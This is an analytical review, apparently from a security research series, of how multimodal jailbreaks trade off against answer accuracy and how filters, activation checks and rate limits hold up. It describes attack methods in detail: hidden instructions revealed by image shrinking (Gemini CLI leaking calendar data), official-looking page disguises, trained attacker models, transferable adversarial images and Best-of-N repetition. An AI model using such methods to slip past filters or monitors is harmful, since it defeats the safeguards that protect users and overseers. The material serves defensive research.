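Across all the models, scores fell 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. This may be because decoding uses capacity the model needs for reasoning, and early mistakes then spoil later steps. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks.

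The two studies reached different conclusions about whether capability reduces the tax, but they tested different attacks as well as different models. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, and left out attacks in which another model rewrites the prompt, which had the highest tax in the earlier study. So the 7.7% figure doesn't show that the tax would be low for a strong model under every kind of jailbreak.

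### From test scores to harmful help

A multiple-choice test is easier for a model than the task a real attacker sets. In many of the trials by Zhu and colleagues, the model reasoned about a disguised question and then received the possible answers in plain text. An attacker who wants forbidden instructions has no list of answers to supply, and needs the model to write a long answer that also gets past the filter.

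A preliminary trial with a biology research agent suggests that jailbreaks reduce performance more on longer tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced the agent's score by an average of 40%, while a similar version of Opus 4.6 lost 8–15% on the question-and-answer tests. Without further instructions, the agent decoded a ciphered instruction once and did everything else in plain text, where a monitor could have caught it. The researchers therefore told it to keep working in cipher. It only partly complied, so the trial doesn't show how much a better-designed attack would reduce accuracy.

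A percentage also doesn't show how much a mistake matters. One wrong step may ruin a laboratory procedure. An expert might correct it at once, but a person who needed a model to explain the procedure may not notice it. The same drop in accuracy could therefore stop a beginner but only inconvenience an expert.

### Questions in pictures and speech

Nobody seems to have measured the jailbreak tax for pictures or sound. Researchers have done half of the experiment by giving models the same harmless questions in different forms.

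*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared typed questions with images of the same text. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) did the same with GPQA Diamond. *PARSA-Bench* (2026) compared written and spoken Persian.

| Model | Questions | Typed | In a picture or spoken | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | VISTA-Bench, picture | 81.9% | 80.3% | 2.0% |
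| GPT-5.2 | VISTA-Bench, picture | 69.5% | 57.8% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPQA Diamond, picture | 82.0% | 77.8% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | GPQA Diamond, picture | 76.1% | 66.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | Persian reading comprehension, speech | 97.8% | 92.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | Persian multiple choice, speech | 59.4% | 40.2% | 32.3% |

Scores again seem to fall more on harder questions. The three models that Lau and colleagues tested on GPQA Diamond lost an average of 7.5 points there, but only 2.5 points on an easier maths test.

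Liu and colleagues think models do worse on pictures of questions mostly because they misread the text. A small Qwen model scored 76.0% on typed general-knowledge questions, 68.5% on pictures of them in a plain font, and 64.5% when the font imitated handwriting. Lau and colleagues think that models often read the words correctly but reason less well about them. Their best evidence comes from a similar Qwen model on the maths test. It scored 75.5% on typed questions and 70.9% on pictures, but 76.4% when it copied out the question before answering from its copy. Both explanations can be true, since Lau and colleagues used clean black text and Liu and colleagues also tried fonts that were hard to read.

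Copying out the question removes the loss in accuracy, but it also puts the jailbreaker's request into plain text, where a filter can read it. The agent that decoded its instructions also put them into plain text.

Developers can also train a model so that it no longer loses accuracy when it reads text from a picture. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that light fine-tuning made models at least as accurate with pictures of text as with the text itself. Developers have good reason to do this because people want help with photographed homework and scanned letters, but it would also let attackers disguise requests as pictures with less loss of accuracy in the answers.

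The largest published gap between text and speech is misleading. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.8% on competition maths in text, while OpenAI's voice model scored 6.1%. But these are different models, and the voice model had to start talking almost immediately.

Voice models have improved quickly on spoken logic puzzles. GPT-4o scored 92% in text and 66% with spoken input and output, according to Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024). The best voice model now scores 99.7%, and several others score above 98%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The puzzles are now too easy to show whether the best models still do worse with speech than with text on harder questions.

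### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would combine these comparisons with the method of Nikolić and colleagues:

1. Take difficult questions with answers that researchers can check, and train a model to refuse them. Keep an untrained copy to measure its normal accuracy.
2. Present each question as typed text, as a clean picture, as speech and as a request split between text and picture. Make distorted versions of the pictures and recordings in several strengths.
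3. For every version, record whether the model answers, whether it is right and whether a filter detects the request.
4. Repeat the test with weaker and stronger models, and include some tasks that need long written answers.

If increasing the distortion makes the model's answers deteriorate before the filter stops detecting the request, jailbreakers are in the same position as spammers. If the filter fails while the answers are still good, jailbreakers are closer to malware authors.

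Optimised images would need a separate test, because the user can type the question in ordinary words and use the image only to stop the model from refusing. The model then has nothing to decode, so the loss in answer quality might be close to zero.

### Better readers and better filters

Whether the accuracy lost to jailbreaking protects anyone also depends on what other models the attacker could use. Gemma 4 is an open-weight model, so people can retrain it to stop refusing, and Nikolić and colleagues found that this kind of retraining reduced Llama models' accuracy only slightly. Gemma scored 76.1% on typed GPQA Diamond questions, almost twice what Haiku 4.5 scored when jailbroken. An attacker would therefore do better to use a retrained Gemma than to disguise requests to Haiku.

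Opus 4.6 scored 87.3% when jailbroken, so it would still be worth attacking. Its tax would have to reach

$$1 - \frac{76.1}{92.4} \approx 0.18$$

or 18%, before Gemma did as well. This is a rough comparison, because the two teams ran the test differently, but it shows why a tax of a few per cent gives a developer little protection. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe.

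Spammers could distort an advert only so far before people could no longer read it, and people did not get much better at reading such text between 2003 and 2007. Models have improved at reading ciphers, pictures and speech within a year or two, so this limit seems to be weakening for jailbreaks.

Defenders can reply that better models also make better filters. Anthropic builds its classifiers from its own models, and switching to a newer model, along with other engineering changes, cut the cost of running the classifier that makes the final decision to about a third. A filter also has an easier task than the model it protects. It only has to detect that someone is asking about virology, or has gone to unusual lengths to hide what they are asking, while the model has to answer the question.

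The evidence for this reply is fairly good. Zhu and colleagues put 25 harmful biology requests through each jailbreak and checked the results with Anthropic's latest classifier. Most of the jailbreaks got almost nothing past it. Some elaborate ciphers got between 52% and 92% of requests through but reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third, a trade-off like the one spammers faced. The main exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that got at least 92% through and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

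Better models will help the defender only if the filter improves along with the model it guards. Anthropic's newer classifier is based on Haiku 4.5, because a filter that checks so much traffic has to use little compute. Disguises that barely affected Opus 4.6 cut Haiku 4.5's accuracy by a third.

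## Whether a filter can read what the model reads

A filter as capable as the model it guards can still fail if it receives a different version of the input.

Spammers exploited such differences before they turned to pictures. Many emails use HTML, the language of web pages, and a spammer could put an invisible comment in the middle of a word. The recipient's mail program ignored the comment and displayed the whole word, but a filter that read the raw message found two meaningless fragments. Malware authors similarly hid malware in damaged archives. A scanner that couldn't open the archive might let it through, and the victim's software would then repair and unpack it.

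The obvious fix was to make the filter process each message as the recipient's software would. That was hard because people used dozens of mail programs, which could display the same message differently. It is easier for an AI developer, which usually runs both the filter and the model and can give them exactly the same pixels and sound. But a company that buys its filter from one supplier and its model from another may not know how either product alters an image before analyzing it.

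### Different versions of the same input

Many AI systems shrink large images before passing them to the model. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates an attack using pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions after shrinking. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, emailed a user's calendar data to the attacker after the user gave it one of these pictures. The attack worked partly because a default setting for the connected email and calendar tools approved every action without asking the user.

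The team got similar pictures to work on Google Assistant on an Android phone, on an agent called Genspark and on several other Gemini products. One of them, Vertex AI Studio, showed users the full-size picture, so they could not have noticed the instructions.

Suppose a system shrinks a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. The other 15 affect what a person sees but not what the model receives. Most real systems blend neighbouring pixels, but some pixels still count for more than others. The attacker has to know which shrinking method the target uses, and Trail of Bits had to work this out separately for each system.

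A filter can avoid the problem by checking the shrunken copy. Trail of Bits would prefer that developers limit upload size instead of shrinking images, or at least show users the picture the model receives. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk based on the same work, extends the warning to audio processing.

In the tests by İncidelen and colleagues, models could read the softly shaded phrases reliably only after the picture was shrunk. If a developer used one of those models both as a filter on the original picture and as an assistant on a small copy, the assistant could follow instructions that the filter had been unable to read.

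Faint text causes a different mismatch. A picture can contain words that differ from their background by one or two brightness levels out of 256. A person sees an empty area, and OCR software that first converts the picture to pure black and white may erase the words. The model still receives the small differences as numbers and may be able to read the words.

A PDF can hold a picture of each page and a separate layer of text for searching and copying, and the two don't have to match. A filter that reads the text layer could approve an innocent letter while the model reads something else in the picture. The same problem can occur if the filter checks the picture and the model reads the text.

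Transcribing speech usually loses the tone. "You have a lovely family" may be a compliment or a threat, and a transcript doesn't show which. It also leaves out background sounds and may leave out who is speaking. If a scammer asks a voice model to imitate a frightened grandchild, the transcript of the model's audio could look like an ordinary request for help.

Some filters don't receive the picture or video at all. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which compares safety filters, gave filters built for text only the written part of each request. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), which tests systems that generate video with sound, gave filters built for text and images only the text when a request included a video. The researchers planned for these limits, but a company that adds video to its product and keeps its old filter creates the same gap, perhaps without noticing.

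### Turning everything into text

One way to make the filter and the model read an input the same way is to turn every input into text, using OCR for writing, captions for pictures and transcripts for speech. The developer can then use text filters, which have had the most training and testing. If someone asks how to make "the thing in the photo", the system can put the caption next to the question so that the filter checks them together.

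However, a caption helps only if it mentions the relevant part of the image. A captioning model describing a photograph of a cluttered workbench may leave out the one bottle the user is asking about. The developer can also show the captioning model the user's question, but that gives an attacker a way to influence the caption.

Developers can give the text only to the filter and let the main model process the original picture. This keeps the model useful, but what the filter reads may not match what the model reads. Or they can give the main model the text instead of the picture. The model then gets no more information about the picture than the filter does, and an optimised image loses its effect unless it also caused an error in the software that described it. But the model can no longer answer questions about anything the description left out.

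A defence called ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On") takes the second approach with images it suspects. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures. On harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, ECSO reduced the attack success rate from 81% to 23%, but it also reduced the model's score on MME, a broad test of harmless picture questions, by 14%. That is a large loss for a product whose users mostly want help with ordinary photographs. The extra text that the system generates also costs money.

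The loss would be smaller with pictures that contain only writing. In the experiments by Lau and colleagues, one model did slightly better on pictures of maths questions when it copied them out first. A developer could give the filter a transcript of each document or screenshot and give the model the original, with little effect on honest users. Photographs, music and video lose much more when converted to text.

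### Filters that take pictures and sound directly

A filter that takes pictures and sound directly can avoid the translation. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two such filters, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 181,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. The filters write out reasoning before they give a verdict, and the training rewarded them for being correct and brief. The developer has to run this second multimodal model on every request and wait for it to write its reasoning.

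*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as filters on about 184,000 examples from 37 existing collections. More than half of the examples were jailbreaks, of 22 kinds. Some of the models were dedicated filters, and others were general models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, that the team asked to judge each request. Large general models did well without special training. But even the best dedicated filters had trouble with elaborate jailbreaks and with requests that hid their purpose across modalities, which are the cases that most need a multimodal filter.

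Two further tests suggest a reason. In the first, Wang and colleagues replaced the pictures with blank ones of the same size and the recordings with silence of the same length. In the second, they added stock phrases from known jailbreaks to harmless pictures, recordings and videos. One such phrase was a request to list in detail the steps of an activity named in the image. None of these inputs contained anything harmful, but the filters flagged a substantial number in both tests. The filters had apparently learned to react to the typed words without properly checking the picture.

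The spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked also relied on words that happened to be common in spam. A multimodal filter that relied on phrases common in jailbreaks would miss an attacker who avoided them. It might also block someone who photographs the assembly diagram for a flat-pack wardrobe and asks for detailed steps.

Better training data may correct the habit, but it won't necessarily help a filter that reads less well than the model it guards. The two GuardReasoner-Omni filters started from Qwen2.5-Omni, a fairly small open model from 2025. Large general models did well in *Omni-UBench*, which suggests that a bigger filter would do better, but using one to check every request would be expensive.

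Attackers can also try to make these filters flag harmless inputs as dangerous. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attack that does this to four multimodal filters. Someone might use it to get a marketplace to reject a rival's product photos. Making a filter stricter in response to missed attacks would make this sabotage easier.

### Using the model's own activations

A developer can also check the activations that the model computes from its input. The model computes these after any shrinking, decoding or blending of the picture, so the check can't receive a different version from the one the model processes. Anthropic's probe checks activations, but its published tests used text. Wei and colleagues developed a defence specifically for images.

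Wei and colleagues began with a weakness of LLaVA-1.5. Adding a blank picture to one set of harmful typed requests raised their success rate by about 28%. A blank picture can hardly have hidden the requests from the model, and many of the harmful answers included a safety warning. The researchers concluded that the model had detected the harm, but that the picture had shifted its activations away from the pattern that leads to a refusal.

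Their defence measures that shift and removes it:

1. Collect 50 harmful requests that the model answered and 50 that it refused. Average the activations in each group, and draw an arrow of length 1 from the refused average towards the answered one. Call this arrow $d$.
2. When a new request arrives, run the model once with the picture and once without it. The difference between the two sets of activations, $\Delta h$, is the effect of the picture.
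3. Calculate how much of that effect points along the arrow: $s = \Delta h \cdot d$.
4. If this makes up a large enough part of the whole effect, subtract it from the activations $h$ before the model starts to answer:

$$\hat{h} = h - s\,d \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{s}{\|\Delta h\|} > 0.2$$

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the picture moves the activations by (3, 4) and the arrow is (1, 0). Then $s$ is 3, the whole effect has length 5, and the ratio is 0.6. Because this is above 0.2, the defence subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4), which may represent the dog in the picture. In the team's tests, the ratio was usually below 0.1 for harmless requests and above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks.

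The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. The harmful requests came with a generated picture and an image of the key words. AdaShield adds a written warning to the prompt.

| Defence | Harmful requests that succeed | Science questions correct | Score on general picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 64.0% | 32.1 |
| AdaShield | 29.0% | 39.5% | 27.3 |
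| ECSO (pictures into text) | 31.6% | 57.8% | 30.1 |
| Removing the shift | 12.4% | 64.0% | 31.6 |

Removing the shift did best on both safety and usefulness, and it adds little computation because the two extra runs stop before the model writes anything. But the test requests came from the same collection as the 100 examples used for the arrow, though the team excluded those examples from the test. On another collection, RedTeam2K, 21.9% of the requests still succeeded, about the same as with AdaShield.

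The typed part of those requests was openly harmful. When the harm was only in the picture, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate from 67% to 35% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 68% to 4% on a larger model, InternVL-Chat. The difference may depend on whether the model understands the picture well enough to refuse, since removing the shift doesn't help it recognise what the picture shows.

The defence also kept attack success rates low against an attacker who knew how it worked and had full access to the model, but Wei and colleagues tested nothing larger than 19 billion parameters, and the three main models were old by 2026. The method does not stop typed jailbreaks, and only someone who can change a model's activations can use it. That person could also misuse it, since pushing the activations in the opposite direction turned between 68% and 80% of refusals into harmful answers.

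### New attacks on commercial models

*Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attacker model that improves through training. The attacker writes a message and a description of a picture, an image generator draws the picture, and the target model replies. Another model scores the reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as a success. The team trained the attacker against GPT-4o, first by improving its instructions and then by adjusting its parameters. Its success rate rose from 35% to 69% with the better instructions, and to 82% with both.

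The trained attacker had two rounds for each of 1,680 harmful requests. Three older attacks with fixed picture layouts succeeded 10–13% of the time against the same model. The trained attacker also succeeded on about 80% of requests against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and ByteDance's Seed 2.0, neither of which it had trained on.

The team then added four defences to GPT-4o, one at a time. AdaShield and VLMGuard-R1 change the prompt, while Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard filter the model's answer. VisCo and IDEATOR are earlier attacks that revise each attempt but don't learn from one request to the next.

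| Attack | No added defence | AdaShield | VLMGuard-R1 | Llama Guard 4 | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisCo | 54.2% | 39.4% | 34.7% | 39.6% | 44.2% |
| IDEATOR | 61.9% | 48.0% | 42.7% | 41.1% | 49.6% |
| Trained attacker | 82.0% | 52.7% | 49.2% | 54.2% | 64.2% |

Every defence helped, but the trained attacker still succeeded about half the time or more. It hadn't been trained against any of them, so an attacker that had would probably succeed more often. The two filters judged written answers, which they could read, so an inability to read the picture can't explain what they missed.

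A study from November 2026 points the same way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dressed in Authority*, placed photographs and reworded requests in pages that looked like journal articles, newspaper reports or official forms. They tried this on 500 harmful requests with three fairly recent models:

| Model | Original picture and request | Official-looking page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.4% | 61.2% |
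| Gemini 3 | 7.8% | 63.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 18.6% | 60.2% |

The attack succeeded 65–69% of the time on four other models, which were tested on a larger set of 2,500 requests. The new wording and the page design both contributed. GPT-4o answered 9% of the original requests, 35% after rewording and 66% when the reworded request appeared in an official-looking page. Removing the logos from imitation *Nature* pages reduced success from 74% to 54%. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that models learn to trust such designs because their training data contains many genuine papers, forms and news pages.

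The attack succeeded about 54% of the time when Llama Guard 3 checked the input text, and about 53% when Llama Guard 4 checked both the text and the picture. If the attack had worked mainly because the filter couldn't see the picture, Llama Guard 4 should have stopped it much more often. Presumably both filters could read the polite new wording and usually classified it as harmless. In one example, Qwen-VL-Max detected the harmful text but treated it as an academic question and answered it.

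A filter therefore needs to classify content accurately as well as read it accurately. A filter that processed the picture exactly as the model does would stop the shrinking attack, but it would have done little against these two.

Both teams reached the commercial models from outside, and Cui, Pang and colleagues used the standard interfaces. Any filters that the developers apply there by default were presumably running, but the success rates don't show how much they contributed. The researchers added the named defences themselves. Anthropic's classifiers, which have the best published results against typed jailbreaks, don't guard any of these models. GPT-4o was also more than two years old by then. The figures don't include any jailbreak tax either, because the scores depended on whether an answer did what the attacker wanted, not on whether it was correct.

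### Whether one image can attack many models

Malware spread widely because millions of computers ran the same operating system, so a virus that worked on one usually worked on the rest. An official-looking page can spread in a similar way because any capable model can read it. But an attacker adjusts an optimised image to one model's internal calculations, so it may not work on others. If it does, one skilled person can make an image for everyone else to download. Otherwise, the attacker needs a new image for each model, and most commercial developers keep their models' parameters secret.

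In 2024 the evidence suggested that such images hardly ever transferred to other models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised images against more than 40 open models. Each image jailbroke the model it was made for, across many different requests, but had little or no effect on others. Optimising one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as optimising it against one, and the image worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

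Jain and colleagues warn that multimodal models can inherit the weaknesses of the encoders they reuse. Schaeffer and colleagues expected jailbreak images to transfer somewhat between models with the same image encoder or the same language model, but they found no transfer there either. They found partial transfer only between nearly identical models. When several models started out identical and some received extra training data, an image made for one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on its own target. Using eight models very similar to a target, the team could make an image that worked almost perfectly on most targets.

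Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Two models can give the same answers while representing the world differently internally. Typed text means roughly the same thing to every model, so a text jailbreak often transfers. A picture reaches the language model as vectors that the model's own adapter produces, so optimising a picture is more like tampering with the model's internal numbers.

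They show this with a simple pair of networks. The first turns an input into $H$ internal numbers and computes its output as a weighted sum of them, with weights $w$. The second computes exactly the same outputs, but has rotated its internal numbers by some random rotation $Q$. If an attacker finds the most damaging change to the first network's internal numbers and makes the same change in the second, then

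$$\frac{\text{effect on the second network}}{\text{effect on the first}} = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The ratio averages zero and typically differs from it by about $1/\sqrt{H}$. With 4,096 internal numbers that is 1/64, so the second network feels less than 2% of the effect, and half the time in the wrong direction.

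Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, but their experiments fit the idea. They trained copies of one Llama model on different data. The copies' internal representations stayed very similar, and attacks on those representations transferred easily from one copy to another. An attack made for an open-weight model may therefore work on many of the products that companies build by adapting it.

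Later work has weakened the 2024 result. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised a single image on one small open model, Qwen2-VL. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 52% of the time on average against five other open models, compared with 6% without the attack. Some of this success came from the accompanying wording. On four of those models, success fell from 58% to 25% when the team removed the image but kept the wording.

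The image was less effective on commercial models. It raised the success rate from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. These are all small models, and the team left out the most harmful requests, which is partly why so many requests succeeded without an attack. The image also transferred less well to larger versions of the same open model. An attacker could use an image like this against some small models, but it is far from a universal attack.

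Images altered to make models see the wrong thing already transfer between models better than image jailbreaks do. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind* (2026) gives examples in which GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as a scene with elephants. Such images could mislead an agent that acts on what it sees, but they are not jailbreaks, and they would be a poor way to hide a forbidden request because the model has to perceive the request to answer it.

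Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, published 47,524 ready-made attacks that combine pictures and text. They generated the attacks against six open models, then tried them on commercial ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks generated against some of the open models carried over better than the rest, so the team made more of those. Defenders can train filters on the collection, but attackers can also download it. The researchers say recent models have become harder to jailbreak cleanly and often give evasive or only partly harmful answers.

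Developers may be able to slow the spread of optimised images by changing the model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image made for one version of a model lost most of its effect after the model had trained for longer, so a routine update may stop the images in circulation from working. Gupta and colleagues suggest that developers might also scramble a model's internal representation on purpose. But some researchers think that the representations of large models are becoming more alike as the models grow. If so, images will transfer more easily, and updates will give less protection.

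Transfer also affects the choice of filter. An optimised image must get past both the filter and the model, and an attacker who can download both can optimise against them together, probably with little extra work. If the filter's parameters are secret, the attacker has to hope that the image transfers to it. A check on the model's own activations always works from the same image as the model, but an optimised image is designed to change those activations. Compared with such a check, a separate filter is more likely to misread an image but less likely to fail on the same image as the model.

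## How many attempts attackers get and how many failures defenders can bear

No filter classifies every picture and sentence correctly, so the value of a defence depends on how many mistakes people can tolerate. Sceptics' strongest objection to the comparison with spam is that email users can tolerate one missed message in a hundred, but one answer about a biological weapon may lead to a disaster. If a single failure can do that much harm, decades of practice at making failures rarer may not be worth much.

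The objection is right about some harms, but most jailbreaks and prompt injections don't lead to harms of that kind.

### Volume and single successes

Suppose attackers make $n$ attempts, and each succeeds with probability $p$. On average, $np$ attempts succeed. Each attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and the filter misses 1% of them, about ten get through. If the developer halves the miss rate, about five get through, which for scam messages halves the harm. But the chance of at least one success falls only from 99.996% to 99.3%, so an attacker who needs just one is hardly worse off. The filter would have to miss only about one attempt in 100,000 to bring that chance down to 1%.

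| Harm | What the attacker needs | Older lesson that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Scam messages, or hidden instructions aimed at any passing AI agent | Many successes | From spam: retrain filters, combine signals, cut off payments |
| Theft from one valuable mailbox or company | One success | From malware: limit what a program can reach |
| A weapon that takes months to develop | Many correct answers over weeks | From both: close accounts and fix weaknesses quickly |
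| Serious harm from one short answer | One success | From file and sender reputation: check who is asking |

Limits such as Microsoft's macro block and CaMeL help protect a single valuable target from theft because they don't depend on recognising each attack. The last row is the hardest case because a developer can't remove a model's ability to answer questions.

The sceptics' own example may belong in the third row. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. They consider a novice who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm and asks a model many questions along the way. If the novice asks $Q$ questions a day, and getting past the safeguards for $r$ answers takes an extra time $E(r)$, the project takes

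$$t = \frac{r}{Q} + E(r)$$

Safeguards that slow down each answer delay a project more when it needs more answers. In an invented example, a novice needs 90 answers and gets three a day without safeguards, so the project takes 30 days. If safeguards add four hours of work per answer, they add 360 hours, or 45 eight-hour days. Some people would give up, and the developer would have more time to notice the rest. If the project needed only two answers, the same safeguards would add one working day.

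A universal jailbreak removes much of this protection, because a novice who finds one can use it for every question. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example figures. The risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, so a developer that fixed the problem within one month would have been in time. They call the simulation's parameters highly uncertain and say the argument is difficult to make for harms that need only a few requests.

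### The odds after 100,000 queries

Cunningham and colleagues counted two serious flaws in 226,000 queries against Anthropic's exchange classifier, which gives a rough value for $p$ of 0.0000088. If every query had that chance, the probability of finding at least one serious flaw would be

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{2}{226{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%, \qquad 1-\left(1-\tfrac{2}{226{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 59\%$$

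Attackers would have a 50% chance of finding a flaw after about 78,000 queries. But this estimate is based on only two flaws, so a standard 95% range for the true rate would put the chance after 100,000 queries between 10% and 96%.

Attackers learn from failures, so their later attempts are usually better than their first. The calculation leaves this out, because it gives every query the same chance of success. The one universal jailbreak that testers found for the exchange classifier came from 100 hours of work, not from 226,000 people making one attempt each.

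Attackers also copy each other. *Security Stress Test*, a security test of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier version still worked unchanged. Someone who copied it could expect to succeed almost immediately, even if its inventor had needed thousands of tries. Developers can lower attackers' odds by closing accounts and training filters on the attempts they detect.

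Requests also differ in difficulty, which affects how much repeated tries help. Suppose 1% of all attempts succeed. If every request has a 1% chance on each try, 63% of requests will succeed within 100 tries. But if one request in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the overall rate is still 1% and the extra tries achieve nothing.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues measured how much attackers gain from persistence alone. They sent each of 159 harmful requests repeatedly, with small random changes, until the model gave a harmful answer or they reached a limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in ordinary text, 41% within 100 altered tries, and 78% within 10,000.

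Success also rose with the number of tries when the team put the requests in images or speech:

| Model | Text, up to 10,000 tries | Images, up to 7,200 | Speech, up to 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | Not supported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

The speech result for GPT-4o comes from its real-time voice version. Image attacks were consistently less effective than text attacks with the same number of tries, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was more vulnerable to speech than to text. Running the text attack on GPT-4o with up to 100 tries cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

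When the team sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Models choose their words partly at random, so luck contributed to many of the successes.

These results show that the lottery formula can be badly wrong. If all 159 requests had been equally difficult, a 41% success rate after 100 tries would imply a chance of about 0.5% per try, and practically every request would have succeeded long before 10,000 tries. But 22% still had not, because the easy requests succeeded early and the remaining ones were harder.

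Hughes and colleagues found that another formula fitted better. If $S$ is the share of requests that succeed within $N$ tries, then

$$-\ln S = aN^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fitted the formula to the same data and got $a = 3.436$ and $b = 0.312$ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those values give 44% after 100 tries and 82% after 10,000, close to the measured 41% and 78%. But one of the seven models, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the formula.

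### What later work found

Testing a model with 10,000 tries per request is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each request has its own chance of success. If $F_n$ is the share of requests that have not succeeded after $n$ tries, they predict the share after a larger number $N$ as

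$$F_N = F_n\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The value of $\alpha$ is lower when more of the requests are very hard. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and 60% of requests have still not succeeded after 100 tries. Since $10^{-0.3}$ is about a half, each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves that share, to about 30% after 1,000 tries and 15% after 10,000. Using 100 tries per request, the team predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

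Feng and colleagues also found that the attack that works better on the first try can work less well over repeated tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes did worse than another attack at first but had overtaken it by the fifteenth try. A developer that tests each attack only once may therefore prepare for the one that is weaker over many tries.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the formulas with a fixed exponent, such as $b$ or $\alpha$. In Biroli's model, the exponent grows slowly with the number of attempts, so the attacker's remaining failures disappear faster. A forecast based on a fixed exponent would then be too optimistic for the defender. This is consistent with Hughes and colleagues' finding that their forecasts of attack success were too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable. But Biroli tested only open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters,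 so the result may not hold for the largest models.

Some defences stop simple repetition. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tried the original Best-of-N attack on three small open models protected by SAGE, which tells the model to judge a request before answering it. With 100 tries, the attack succeeded on at most 3% of requests, compared with between 62% and 92% without SAGE. Stronger attacks did better, and they exposed a problem with how researchers usually report results. This is what happened to 100 requests on one of the models, Gemma 2 9B:

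| Defence | Single tries stopped | Requests lost within 100 tries | Requests the lottery formula would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 12 | 18 |
| LlamaGuard 3 (separate filter) | 95.6% | 10 | 99 |

SAGE let through far fewer single tries than the filter, but a persistent attacker still got at least as many requests past SAGE because its failures were spread more widely, while the filter's were concentrated on a few requests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trace the difference partly to chance. With SAGE, the model judges the request and answers it in the same output, so each new try is another opportunity to misjudge it. A separate filter that always gives the same verdict on the same input doesn't have this weakness. They recommend using one, although they did not measure its cost or how many harmless requests it would block.

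### What 33,000 accounts would cost

An attacker can make hundreds of thousands of attempts only if the developer lets them continue. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack of that name beat leading classifiers in February 2026 for a few hundred dollars. It took about 660,000 queries to beat Anthropic's, and the accounts used were exempt from bans. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed measures against the attack.

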